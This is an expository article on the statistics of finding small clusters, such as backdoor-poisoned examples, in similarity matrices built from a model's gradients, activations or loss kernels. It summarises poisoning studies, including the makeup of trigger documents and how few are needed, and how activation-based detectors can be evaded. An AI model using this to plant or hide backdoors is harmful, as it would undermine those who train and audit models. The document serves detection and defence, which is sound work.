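# Statistical limits on finding small behavioural clusters in training-data similarity graphs

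## Small clusters in a similarity matrix, and how spectral clustering finds them

A trained model can be used to compare the examples it learned from. Two examples are similar if they push the model's parameters in the same direction during training, or if they activate the same internal units when the model processes them. A similarity matrix is a table of these comparisons for every pair of examples. Researchers search it for clusters, which are groups of examples that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. A large cluster, such as all the computer code in a mixed collection, is usually easy to see, but it is hard to find a few dozen or a few hundred examples, among thousands or millions, that teach the model one particular thing.

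A backdoor is one such case. An attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, typically an odd phrase, with a behaviour they want the model to show only when the trigger appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, made each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (word fragments). A model trained on enough of these documents writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The documents have different openings and different gibberish, but they all train the model to make the same association, which may make them cluster.

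The other case is a narrow skill that few examples require. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted confidently and correctly, and divided them into 400 clusters, averaging 25 tokens each. In one cluster, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. Nobody planted these groups, so there is no list of true members to check them against.

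### From examples to a matrix

The search starts with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each example. A common choice is the gradient of the model's loss on that example. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the example, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each parameter. Michaud and colleagues used the smallest model in its family, which still has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layer, so each gradient has millions of entries. An alternative is to use activations, the outputs of the model's internal units as it processes the example, which give a much shorter vector.

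The cosine compares two vectors by direction and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For n examples, the cosines fill an n-by-n similarity matrix with ones down the diagonal. Michaud and colleagues' 10,000 tokens make a matrix of 100 million entries, or about 50 million distinct pairs. The matrix also defines a graph in which each example is a point and the similarity between two examples is the weight of the edge that joins them. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, describes the aim as splitting the points so that edges within a group have high weights and edges between groups have low weights.

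### Spectral clustering on six examples

Spectral clustering finds clusters using eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix K is a vector v that is only rescaled when multiplied by K, so Kv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. An eigenvector of a similarity matrix has one entry per example, so it describes a pattern across the examples, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the similarities follow that pattern. The leading eigenvectors are the ones with the largest eigenvalues. The review *Approximating Spectral Clustering via Sampling* (2019) traces the idea back to Fiedler and sets out the standard procedure, which is to build the matrix, compute a few eigenvectors, and group the examples by their entries in them.

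Suppose a dataset has six examples. Examples 1 and 2 form a cluster and have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Every other pair has a cosine similarity of 0.2, because all six examples have something in common, such as being in English.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **2** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **3** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
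| **4** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **5** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **6** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The leading eigenvector of this table has eigenvalue 2.27 and entries in the proportions 1, 1, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59. It reflects both the cluster and whatever the whole collection has in common, and in a large matrix the common part would hide the cluster.

Centring removes it by subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole table. Subtracting the average vector from every example before multiplying them together gives the same result. In the table above, rows 1 and 2 have mean 0.433, the other rows 0.333, and the whole table 0.367. The entry for the pair 1 and 2 therefore becomes 0.8 − 0.433 − 0.433 + 0.367 = 0.3.

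| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **2** | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **3** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **4** | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **5** | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| **6** | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The vector (2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.2. The first row gives 0.5×2 + 0.3×2 + 4×0.2 = 2.4, which is 1.2 times 2. The third gives −0.4 − 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −1.2, which is 1.2 times −1. The remaining rows repeat these two sums. The other eigenvalues are 0.8 (three times), 0.2 and 0, so 1.2 is the largest. Without the cluster, every pair would have similarity 0.2, five eigenvalues would equal 0.8 and the sixth would be 0, so the cluster raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.8 to 1.2.

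Each example now has a short row of numbers, its entries in the leading eigenvectors. The last step is to group these rows with an algorithm such as k-means, which repeatedly assigns each row to the nearest of several centres and then moves the centres. Here each row is a single number, 2 or −1, so any cut between those values isolates the pair.

Von Luxburg's version uses a related matrix, the graph Laplacian, which has each example's total similarity on the diagonal and the similarities, with their signs reversed, everywhere else. Its useful eigenvectors are those with the smallest eigenvalues. The eigenvector with the very smallest eigenvalue has the same entry for every example, so in a connected graph it carries no information about groups. Centring removes that vector at the start. The tutorial also requires non-negative similarities, and cosines can be negative, so Michaud and colleagues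 converted cosines to angular similarities before clustering.

In real matrices, some examples are similar only by chance. Suppose that examples 5 and 6 also have a cosine of 0.8, but by chance. The leading eigenvector becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.4. The true pair is at one end and the accidental pair at the other, and nothing in the matrix shows which is real. Such a coincidence would be unlikely among 15 pairs, but among 50 million, some large accidental similarities are certain.

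### Detection and recovery

Detection means deciding whether a cluster exists, and recovery means identifying its members. Dadon, Huleihel and Bendory (2023), in *Detection and Recovery of Hidden Submatrices*, define both for an n-by-n table of random noise. Under the null hypothesis, every entry has mean 0 and variance 1. Under the alternative, the entries of a k-by-k block somewhere in the table have a higher mean. A detection test succeeds if the sum of its false-alarm and miss probabilities goes to zero as the table grows. Exact recovery means identifying the whole block, while in a weaker version any fixed fraction of it is enough.

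Detecting a block and locating it can need different amounts of signal. Adding up every entry in the table is a good detection test. The block contributes k² times the raise in its mean and the noise contributes about n, so the test works when the raise is well above n/k². However, the total doesn't show where the block is. Fast recovery methods need a raise of about √n/k when k is larger than √n. With n = 10,000 and k = 250, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the thresholds are 0.16 for detection and 0.4 for recovery. Between them, the test can detect the block, but no known fast method can locate it.

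This gap is less useful for training data than it looks. The summing test works only if the average of the noise is known beforehand, and centring makes the total exactly zero. The entries of a similarity matrix also aren't independent, because all n² of them are computed from just n vectors. Detection and recovery are still different problems, and *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) treats recovery as a separate problem whose limits depend on the shape of the hidden structure and on whether computing power is unlimited.

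Most of this theory grew out of community detection, the study of how to divide a network into groups of points that connect to the rest in similar ways. Its standard test case is the stochastic block model, which generates random graphs whose true communities are known. Each point has a hidden community label, and each pair of points is joined with a probability that depends only on their two labels. Abbe (2017), in *Community detection and stochastic block models*, surveys the results, many of which are sharp thresholds. For example, if a graph of n points has two equal communities, and pairs are joined with probability a/n inside a community and b/n across, then it is possible to guess the labels better than chance when (a − b)² exceeds 2(a + b), and impossible when it is smaller. The communities are partly recoverable when a = 5 and b = 1, since 16 is more than 12, but not when a = 4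 and b = 1, since 9 is less than 10, even though a pair inside a community is still four times as likely to be joined as a pair across. (Abbe uses "detection" for this weak form of recovery, and "distinguishability" for the yes-or-no question.) A similarity matrix fits the same framework as a graph with weighted edges. However, the survey's main results rely on an assumption that fits small clusters badly, that every community is a fixed share of the whole, as in its example of 1,222 political blogs that fall into two camps of 48% and 52%.

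### Five quantities that govern the search

Here n is the number of examples searched, and k is the number in the small cluster. A larger cluster is easier to find because each member has more examples similar to it. Adding examples outside the cluster makes the search harder, because some of them will look similar by chance.

The other three describe the vectors. In the simplest model, each example is an average vector plus random noise spread evenly over p independent directions, where p is the effective dimension. Two unrelated examples have a cosine of about 1/√p in size, or 0.01 when p is 10,000. The cluster's members have a different average from the background. The separation ρ is the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the noise variance in one direction. When ρ is larger, the members share a stronger signal and the cluster is easier to find.

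The within-cluster cosine c is the typical similarity between two members, measured from the background average, and it follows from the other two. Set the noise variance per direction to 1. The signal that two members have in common adds ρ to their inner product. Each member's squared length is ρ from the signal plus p from the noise. Dividing gives

$$c=\frac{\rho}{\rho+p}$$

For a given ρ, a larger p makes members look less alike. The accidental cosines also shrink, but only as 1/√p, while c shrinks almost as fast as 1/p, so the cluster stands out less from them.

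Suppose p is 10,000 and ρ is 100. Then c is 0.0099, about the size of the accidental similarities, so no single pair of members stands out. If the cluster has 250 members, however, an outsider's average cosine with all of them typically differs from zero by only about 0.0012, while a member's average is about 0.01, roughly eight times as large. But computing this average requires the list of members, which is not known in advance. A leading eigenvector in effect estimates the list and the averages together. This works while the combined effect of the k members exceeds that of chance patterns among all n examples. The point where it fails is the spectral threshold, which depends jointly on n, k, p and ρ.

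### Why k can stay fixed while n grows

For backdoors, the best evidence on the size of k comes from experiments published by Souly and colleagues in October 2025. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500, and trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. In total, they trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each of 24 configurations.

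They tested each model by having it continue 300 clean text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable the generated text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded writing. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter models even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest models and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter models.

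Results were similar for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack succeeded. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with a backdoor that switches the model's answers from English to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for every dataset size.

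The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the amount of clean data grows, but it can change with other factors. In the same GPT-3.5-turbo set-up, it rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate, the size of each training step, fell by a factor of 16. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that larger models and more harmful behaviours may not follow the pattern. Harder behaviours do seem to need more poison than the 250 documents used in that study. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) could not install a hidden tool-call backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got only a weak effect from 2,500 documents for a behaviour that had to survive later training. Still, the important point for someone searching the data is that an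 attacker need not add more poison just because the collection is larger.

If k stays put while n grows, the cluster's share of the data heads to zero, and its share of the similarity matrix falls much faster, since the matrix grows with the square of n. For a cluster of 250:

| Examples searched (n) | Cluster's share of examples | Pairs inside the cluster, out of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 1 in 1,600 |
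| 1 million | 0.025% | 1 in 16 million |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 1 in 160 billion |

Standard block-model results assume that each community holds a fixed share of the points, so a guarantee for communities that each hold a tenth of them does not carry over to a group whose fraction keeps shrinking as n grows. The searcher has some control over this fraction, because n counts only the examples searched, not the whole training set. A filter that discards clean examples while keeping the poisoned ones raises the fraction and moves the problem to a higher row of the table.

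A narrow skill can keep the same share of the data as the sample grows. If one token in 400 calls on the skill, a sample ten times as large contains ten times as many members. The rarest skills may behave more like backdoors. In their model of how performance improves with data, Michaud and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that a network learns a skill once some threshold number of training examples use it, whatever the size of the training set. If this is right, about that many examples always use the rarest skill a model has learned, even when the training set is a thousand times larger, so the skill's share shrinks as the training set grows.

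## Choosing the similarity measure

The searcher can't choose k, but can choose how to compare examples, which determines p and ρ, and therefore c. The measure that needs the least compute compares activations and takes one pass through the model per example. The measures that need the most compute perturb the model's weights hundreds or thousands of times and record how each example's loss changes. Two examples may be similar under one measure but not another.

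### Activations

Activation cosine is the cosine between two examples' activations at one layer:

$$K_{ij}=\cos(a_i,a_j)$$

Here a is the list of one layer's activations at a chosen token, or their average over all tokens. Computing it takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the model on the example. Two examples count as alike if the model represents them similarly at that layer. This similarity reflects topic, language and style, whether or not the model uses them for the prediction. Two poisoned documents with the same trigger could therefore score as no more alike than their ordinary openings.

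Activations can also fail to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, even when the model has learned the backdoor perfectly. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B, a small Google language model, with several backdoors. They compared four activation-based detectors with one based on losses, and scored each by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). With a fixed trigger phrase and 4,096 training examples, the activation detectors scored 0.94 to 0.97 and the loss-based one 1.00. When the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the activation detectors scored only 0.45 to 0.76, while the loss-based one scored 0.98. When training also penalised any difference between clean and triggered activations,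 the activation detectors scored 0.37 to 0.91 and the loss-based one 1.00. None of the four activation detectors is a plain cosine similarity. The software-engineer result is more relevant than the penalised one, because an attacker who can only add documents to a dataset could produce it but could not impose the penalty.

### Gradients

Gradient cosine compares the gradients g of the two examples' losses at the trained weights:

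$$K_{ij}=\cos(g_i,g_j)$$

A small training step of size η on example i changes the loss on example j by about −η gᵢ·gⱼ, where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the loss on each example. Two examples therefore count as alike if training on one would lower the loss on the other. Computing each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, roughly three times the computation of a forward pass alone.

Gradient cosine does not account for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two examples have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, although their gradients have opposite signs for the second parameter. If most examples in the dataset have a large gradient in the first direction, the high cosine is weak evidence that these two have anything particular in common.

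### Influence

Influence functions reweight the gradients by curvature. They estimate how the loss on one example would change if the training set gave another example more weight and the model settled again:

$$I_{ij}=g_i^{\top}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_j$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures curvature. The damping λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse well defined where the loss is flat. If the curvature in the example above is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the influence without damping is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0, so the two examples now look unrelated. Retraining would barely move the first parameter, because a large move would raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

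Multiplying each gradient by the inverse square root of the damped Hessian, a rescaling called whitening, turns the curvature-weighted inner product into an ordinary dot product, so the searcher can still compute cosines. Whitening may be well suited to finding backdoors. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor which leaves normal performance intact must lie mostly in directions where the clean loss is flat, and dividing by curvature amplifies those directions. They checked this prediction in a toy model.

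The Hessian of a model with 19 million parameters has 360 trillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) describes two of these methods. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this replaces 69 billion entries with about 524,000. TrackStar first compresses the gradients and then estimates curvature from their average products. Both methods need an extra pass over the data. A neural network's Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, so *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, a substitute whose curvature is always positive.

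Most studies of influence score each training example by its effect on one target, such as the loss on a test question. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, and Choi and colleagues point out that a sum near zero can mean either that every member has a weak effect or that strong effects cancel. Clustering should therefore use the full table of pairwise influences rather than each example's effect on a single target.

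### The loss kernel

The loss kernel is the covariance of two examples' losses as the weights vary around their trained values. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define it as

$$K_{ij}=\mathrm{Cov}_w[\ell_i(w),\ell_j(w)]$$

Dividing the covariance of two examples' losses by their standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1. The weight settings w come from a random walk that starts at the trained weights. Each step follows the gradient of the training loss, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards where they started, so the walk stays among settings where the model still works. Two examples count as alike if the same small changes to the model raise or lower both losses.

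For small perturbations δ, the loss on example i changes by about gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that loss. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j is approximately gᵢᵀΣgⱼ, where Σ is the covariance of the perturbations. The walk moves further in flat directions than in steep ones, so Σ behaves like the inverse of a damped Hessian. To first order, the loss kernel is thus an influence function computed without building the Hessian. It also includes higher-order effects, which the gradients at one point cannot capture.

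Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained to do addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between addition and division problems clustered tightly around zero, while those between problems from the same task were much larger. They also computed the kernel for Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 images and 7,500 weight settings, which took three hours on four A100 GPUs. Evaluating the images alone required 75 million forward passes, whereas gradient cosine would need 10,000 forward and backward passes.

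Which method is faster depends on model size. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, found a refined K-FAC (EK-FAC) about five times faster than loss covariance on an image model with 2 million parameters. On the largest language models they timed, loss covariance was about 100 times faster because it avoids the slow step of fitting the curvature. But that comparison covered only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, and EK-FAC's fitting time matters less as the number of scores grows.

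The loss kernel's main weakness is that the random walk's settings affect what counts as similar. Adam and colleagues found that an image's nearest neighbours tended to share its colours when the pull towards the trained weights was weak, and to belong to related categories of object when it was stronger.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how one component of the model responds when an example gets more weight in the training data. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, compute it for component C and example i as

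$$\chi_i^C=-\mathrm{Cov}_w[\phi_C(w),\,\ell_i(w)-L(w)]$$

L is the average loss over all examples, and φ is the rise in that average when only the weights in component C change. A component can be, for example, one attention head, a part of the model that carries information between token positions. Repeating the calculation for every component gives each example a short vector. The searcher compares these vectors and treats examples as similar if they depend on the same components in the same proportions.

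Gordon and colleagues used 32 components for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and estimated each covariance from 400 weight settings. Each run covered 780,000 tokens in context and took up to five days on 16 H200 GPUs. The vectors separated asterisks that mean multiplication from asterisks that mark italics. But 32 numbers leave out a lot, so two unrelated behaviours that use the same heads to the same degree would look identical.

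### How the measure sets c and p

The noise can't spread over more directions than the vectors have entries, so p can't exceed the number of entries. Pythia-70M has 512 activations per token at each layer, so cosines between unrelated examples will typically be at least 1/√512, or 0.044, in size. Gradients have millions of entries, so this limit doesn't matter for them in practice, but they are too big to store. For a million examples and 19 million parameters, they would fill 76 terabytes at four bytes per number.

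The usual remedy is random projection. The searcher multiplies every gradient by the same matrix of random entries, each +1/√d or −1/√d, and keeps the d resulting numbers. With d = 2,500, the million gradients fit in 10 gigabytes. On average, projection leaves the cosine of any pair unchanged, but it adds an error of about 1/√d to each. Squared errors add, so the effective dimension p′ after projection satisfies

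$$\frac{1}{p'}=\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{d}$$

and is always below d. If p was 10,000, projecting to 2,500 dimensions reduces it to 2,000, and accidental cosines grow from 0.010 to 0.022. The within-cluster cosine c doesn't change, so the formula c = ρ/(ρ+p) implies that ρ has fallen in the same proportion as p, from 100 to 20 in the running example. The cluster's distance from the background is the same as before, but the same total noise now occupies a fifth as many directions, so there is five times as much in each.

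Sampling weight settings has the same effect. Each setting gives one loss per example, and to first order that loss changes by the dot product of the example's gradient with a random perturbation. A list of S losses is therefore a random projection of the curvature-weighted gradient to S dimensions. Two unrelated examples show a correlation of about 1/√S by chance, and S replaces d in the formula above. Halving that error takes four times as many settings. Successive steps of the random walk also produce similar weights, so 400 recorded settings may be worth fewer than 400 independent ones. (Gordon and colleagues took 55 steps between recordings to reduce this problem.)

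The table shows the effect on a cluster of 250 examples with ρ = 100 and p = 10,000 before any projection or sampling. An example's average is its mean cosine with the 250 members.

| Measurement | Effective dimension | Accidental cosine | Outsider's typical average | Member's average, as a multiple of outsider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vectors | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0012 | 8.4 |
| 7,500 independent weight settings | 4,286 | 0.015 | 0.0018 | 5.5 |
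| Projection to 2,500 dimensions | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.0026 | 3.8 |
| 400 independent weight settings | 385 | 0.051 | 0.0060 | 1.6 |

With 400 settings, cluster members barely stand out even to a searcher who already has the list of members, so a search without that list will fail in practice.

A smaller p can also help if the discarded directions contain only noise. Suppose the cluster's whole signal lies in 100 of the 10,000 directions. Keeping just those 100 leaves ρ at 100 and reduces p to 100. This raises c from 0.0099 to 0.5, while accidental cosines rise only to 0.1, so any two members would stand out. Random projection can't achieve this because it mixes signal and noise evenly. Choosing a layer, reweighting by curvature and computing susceptibilities all give some directions more weight, and they help only if the cluster's signal lies in those directions.

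### Preparing the vectors

Correlations need centring just as cosines do. The correlation formula already subtracts each example's own average loss across weight settings, but if a bad setting raises every loss at once, that common rise remains and makes all examples look alike. Subtracting the average loss of the whole dataset at each setting removes it. Susceptibilities include this step through the term L.

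Even so, a shared component can survive. In Gordon and colleagues' data, one direction accounted for 71% of the variance of the susceptibility vectors. The average squared cosine between unrelated vectors is roughly the sum of the squared variance shares, and this direction alone contributes 0.71², or 0.50. Cosines between unrelated vectors would then be about 0.7 in size, as if p were 2. Gordon and colleagues rescaled each component to the same variance across examples, then subtracted from each vector the mean of its 32 entries, which they describe as equivalent to removing the dominant direction. At most 31 directions remain, so cosines between unrelated vectors could fall as low as 0.18.

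Other shared components affect only some of the examples. Adam and colleagues found that noise in the unembedding, the final weights that turn activations into predictions, moved the losses of all images with the same label up or down together. The effect was so strong that ten steps of the random walk on an untrained model recovered the labels perfectly. They dealt with this by ignoring links between images with the same label. That would be risky in a search for backdoors, because poisoned examples often share an output, so ignoring those links would remove the cluster as well as the artefact. Leaving the final weights out of the comparison is safer. Sindlinger and colleagues exclude them from their K-FAC curvature estimates.

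Normalising the length of each example's vector stops a few examples with huge gradients or unstable losses from dominating the matrix. Cosines and correlations do this automatically, but they discard information. When Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 ImageNet training images wrong labels, the variance of each image's loss identified the mislabelled ones with an AUROC of 0.958, and a correlation divides that variance out. Normalising also gives short texts more weight. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the training sentences that most influenced a model's answers to factual questions, 22% of the top-ten results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalisation, since one name can account for most of a short text's gradient.

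The choice of layer matters most when similarity is computed from activations. Early layers are closer to the words of a trigger and late layers are closer to the behaviour it causes, so documents that share a trigger but not an output might cluster in early layers and separate in later ones. Middle layers are a common compromise. Gordon and colleagues chose layers 2 to 4 of Pythia-70M for their comparison with activations because middle layers tend to have the most interpretable features.

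The checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, has to be late enough for the model to have learned the behaviour. In Adam and colleagues' image classifier, the kernel had almost no structure at the start. By step 710 it roughly separated animals from objects, and by step 1,388 dogs formed their own group. Some measures detect a behaviour earlier than others. After only 1,024 training examples of the fixed-phrase backdoor, Keenan and colleagues' activation detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.83, while their loss-based detector already scored 0.999. A checkpoint can also be too late. Once the model predicts an example almost perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, and normalising it can magnify the remaining noise.

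### Controlled tests of influence functions

A similarity measure is useful only if high scores go to examples that have something in common. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in 2026 by removing a known property from the training data. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without any sentence that had a given grammatical feature or stated a given fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, so the removed sentences must have mattered. They then ranked about 5 million training sentences by influence on each question and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

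The results depended heavily on the property. With the best measure, 86% of the top ten matches for sentences such as "There are few cars" had the right construction. The best measure reached 51% for two other features, one of which was words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it reached 35% in a general collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical features and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient cosine was consistently the weakest. Keyword search found reflexives with 100% precision, so a searcher should try it first when a behaviour depends on a few known words.

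These percentages overstate how well a clustering search is likely to do. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on a matching incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". The subtraction cancels much of what the two sentences have in common, but a clustering search can't use it because it has no incorrect version to subtract. For reflexives and negation-dependent words, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right training data.

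Individual entries in an influence matrix are therefore unreliable, but averages are more reliable. In the large majority of combinations of feature, method and model size, sentences with the property had higher average influence than the rest. A leading eigenvector also averages over many entries, so it can work where lists of nearest neighbours fail. However, the tests are only indirect evidence about c, because they compare training sentences with test questions, not with one another. The models were also small, with one training run for each amount of data.

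Many of the wrong sentences shared part of the property, as "the boy hurt his knee" does with "the boy hurt himself", so the errors were not random. In the factual tests on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. The background here has its own overlapping groups, unlike in the simple model. Some of its similarities will therefore be much larger than 1/√p, and the searcher can't calculate them from p alone.

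Approximation adds further noise. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying K-FAC to the same model and data. The two that compress the gradients ranked sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The third keeps the training gradients at full size and simplifies the test gradients instead, and its rankings correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75 in a small comparison with 16 pairs of test sentences per feature. Refining the curvature made much less difference, raising average precision from 55.9% to 56.1%.

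Retraining gives a more direct test of influence. Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier on many random subsets of its data and checked how well each method predicted the resulting losses. Loss covariance matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, and both beat plain gradient similarity. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, loss covariance did worse than EK-FAC, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling weight settings for language models. The noise in a language model's loss kernel should therefore be at least 1/√S, since a poorly behaved random walk can add errors that more samples will not remove.

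## Calculating whether a cluster will show in the spectrum

The similarity measure fixes p and ρ. With those and the two counts, n and k, a searcher can work out in advance whether a cluster will produce an eigenvector of its own. In the simplest case, a single cluster sits in isotropic noise, meaning noise of equal strength in all p directions. The cluster then shows when

$$k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho>\sqrt{np}$$

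For a small cluster the bracket is almost 1, so kρ has to exceed √(np). In the running example, k = 250, ρ = 100 and p = 10,000, so kρ is 25,000. With n = 60,000 examples the threshold is about 24,500, which the cluster just exceeds, but with a million examples it rises to 100,000, far above what the cluster reaches.

### The cluster as a rank-one signal

Stack the example vectors as the rows of an n-by-p matrix X and subtract the average row. Measure distances so that the noise variance in each direction is 1, and let Δ be the vector from the background mean to the cluster mean. Its squared length is then ρ. After centring, the expected row is (1 − k/n)Δ for a member and −(k/n)Δ for any other example, so

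$$X=s\,\Delta^{\top}+Z$$

where Z is noise and s is a list with the entry 1 − k/n for each member and −k/n for everyone else. Every row of sΔᵀ is a multiple of the same vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix has a single non-zero singular value, a measure of its overall strength, equal to the length of s times the length of Δ. The squares of the entries of s add up to

$$k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^2+(n-k)\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2=k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

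The singular value of the signal is therefore √(k(1 − k/n)) times the mean shift √ρ.

The rest is easier to follow in terms of variance. Squaring the singular value and dividing by n gives

$$\ell=\frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho$$

Here ℓ is the extra variance the cluster adds along Δ, so the true variance is 1 + ℓ in that direction and 1 in every other. The p-by-p covariance matrix XᵀX/n gives the variances measured in the data. Apart from a constant factor, it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the n-by-n matrix of inner products between examples. The model's vectors all have nearly the same length, so the cosine matrix behaves the same way.

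### Where the signal separates from the noise

Measured variances scatter around the true ones, so among many directions, some will have a measured variance that is too high by chance. If there is no cluster and γ = p/n is below 1, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix fill the range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², a result known as the Marčenko–Pastur law. With a million examples and 10,000 directions, γ is 0.01 and the eigenvalues run from 0.81 to 1.21, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction.

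It would be natural to guess that a cluster must add at least 0.21 to clear this range. In fact 0.1 is enough, because the leading eigenvector doesn't have to point exactly along Δ. It can tilt towards noise directions that happen to vary together with the signal, and so pick up extra variance from them. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, works out how much. The derivation comes down to one equation for the separate eigenvalue λ, in which the average runs over all the noise eigenvalues μ:

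$$\text{average of }\frac{\mu}{\lambda-\mu}=\frac{1}{\ell}$$

The left side shrinks as λ moves up and away from the noise. It is largest when λ sits right at the upper edge of the noise, where it equals 1/√γ. A solution above the edge therefore exists only if 1/ℓ is smaller than 1/√γ, which means

$$\ell>\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Multiplying both sides by n gives the condition at the start of this section. When there is a solution, it is

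$$\lambda=(1+\ell)\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\ell}\right)$$

At ℓ = √γ this equals the edge, (1 + √γ)², so the new eigenvalue separates gradually from the noise eigenvalues as the signal grows.

Random-matrix theorists call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who proved in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005) that the largest eigenvalue separates only if the true variance in some direction exceeds 1 + √(p/n). They said they had no intuitive explanation for the critical value. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data, and they conjectured that real data would have the same threshold. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi worked directly with the rectangular matrix X in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) and proved the result for real matrices too. In their notation the signal's singular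 value must exceed (p/n)^¼, and squaring that gives ℓ > √γ again. Their version also suits small clusters better than Baron's, which gives every example a random Gaussian amount of the signal. In theirs, if the noise is Gaussian, the signal can have any fixed shape, including one confined almost entirely to 250 rows out of a million.

The eigenvalue formula agrees with the one in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values* (2014). *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (Banks, Moore and colleagues, 2017) gives the threshold for data divided into several equal clusters, and with two clusters its condition reduces to the one above. These results all apply in the limit of very large matrices, so in practice the threshold is a narrow band.

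### The threshold as a cosine

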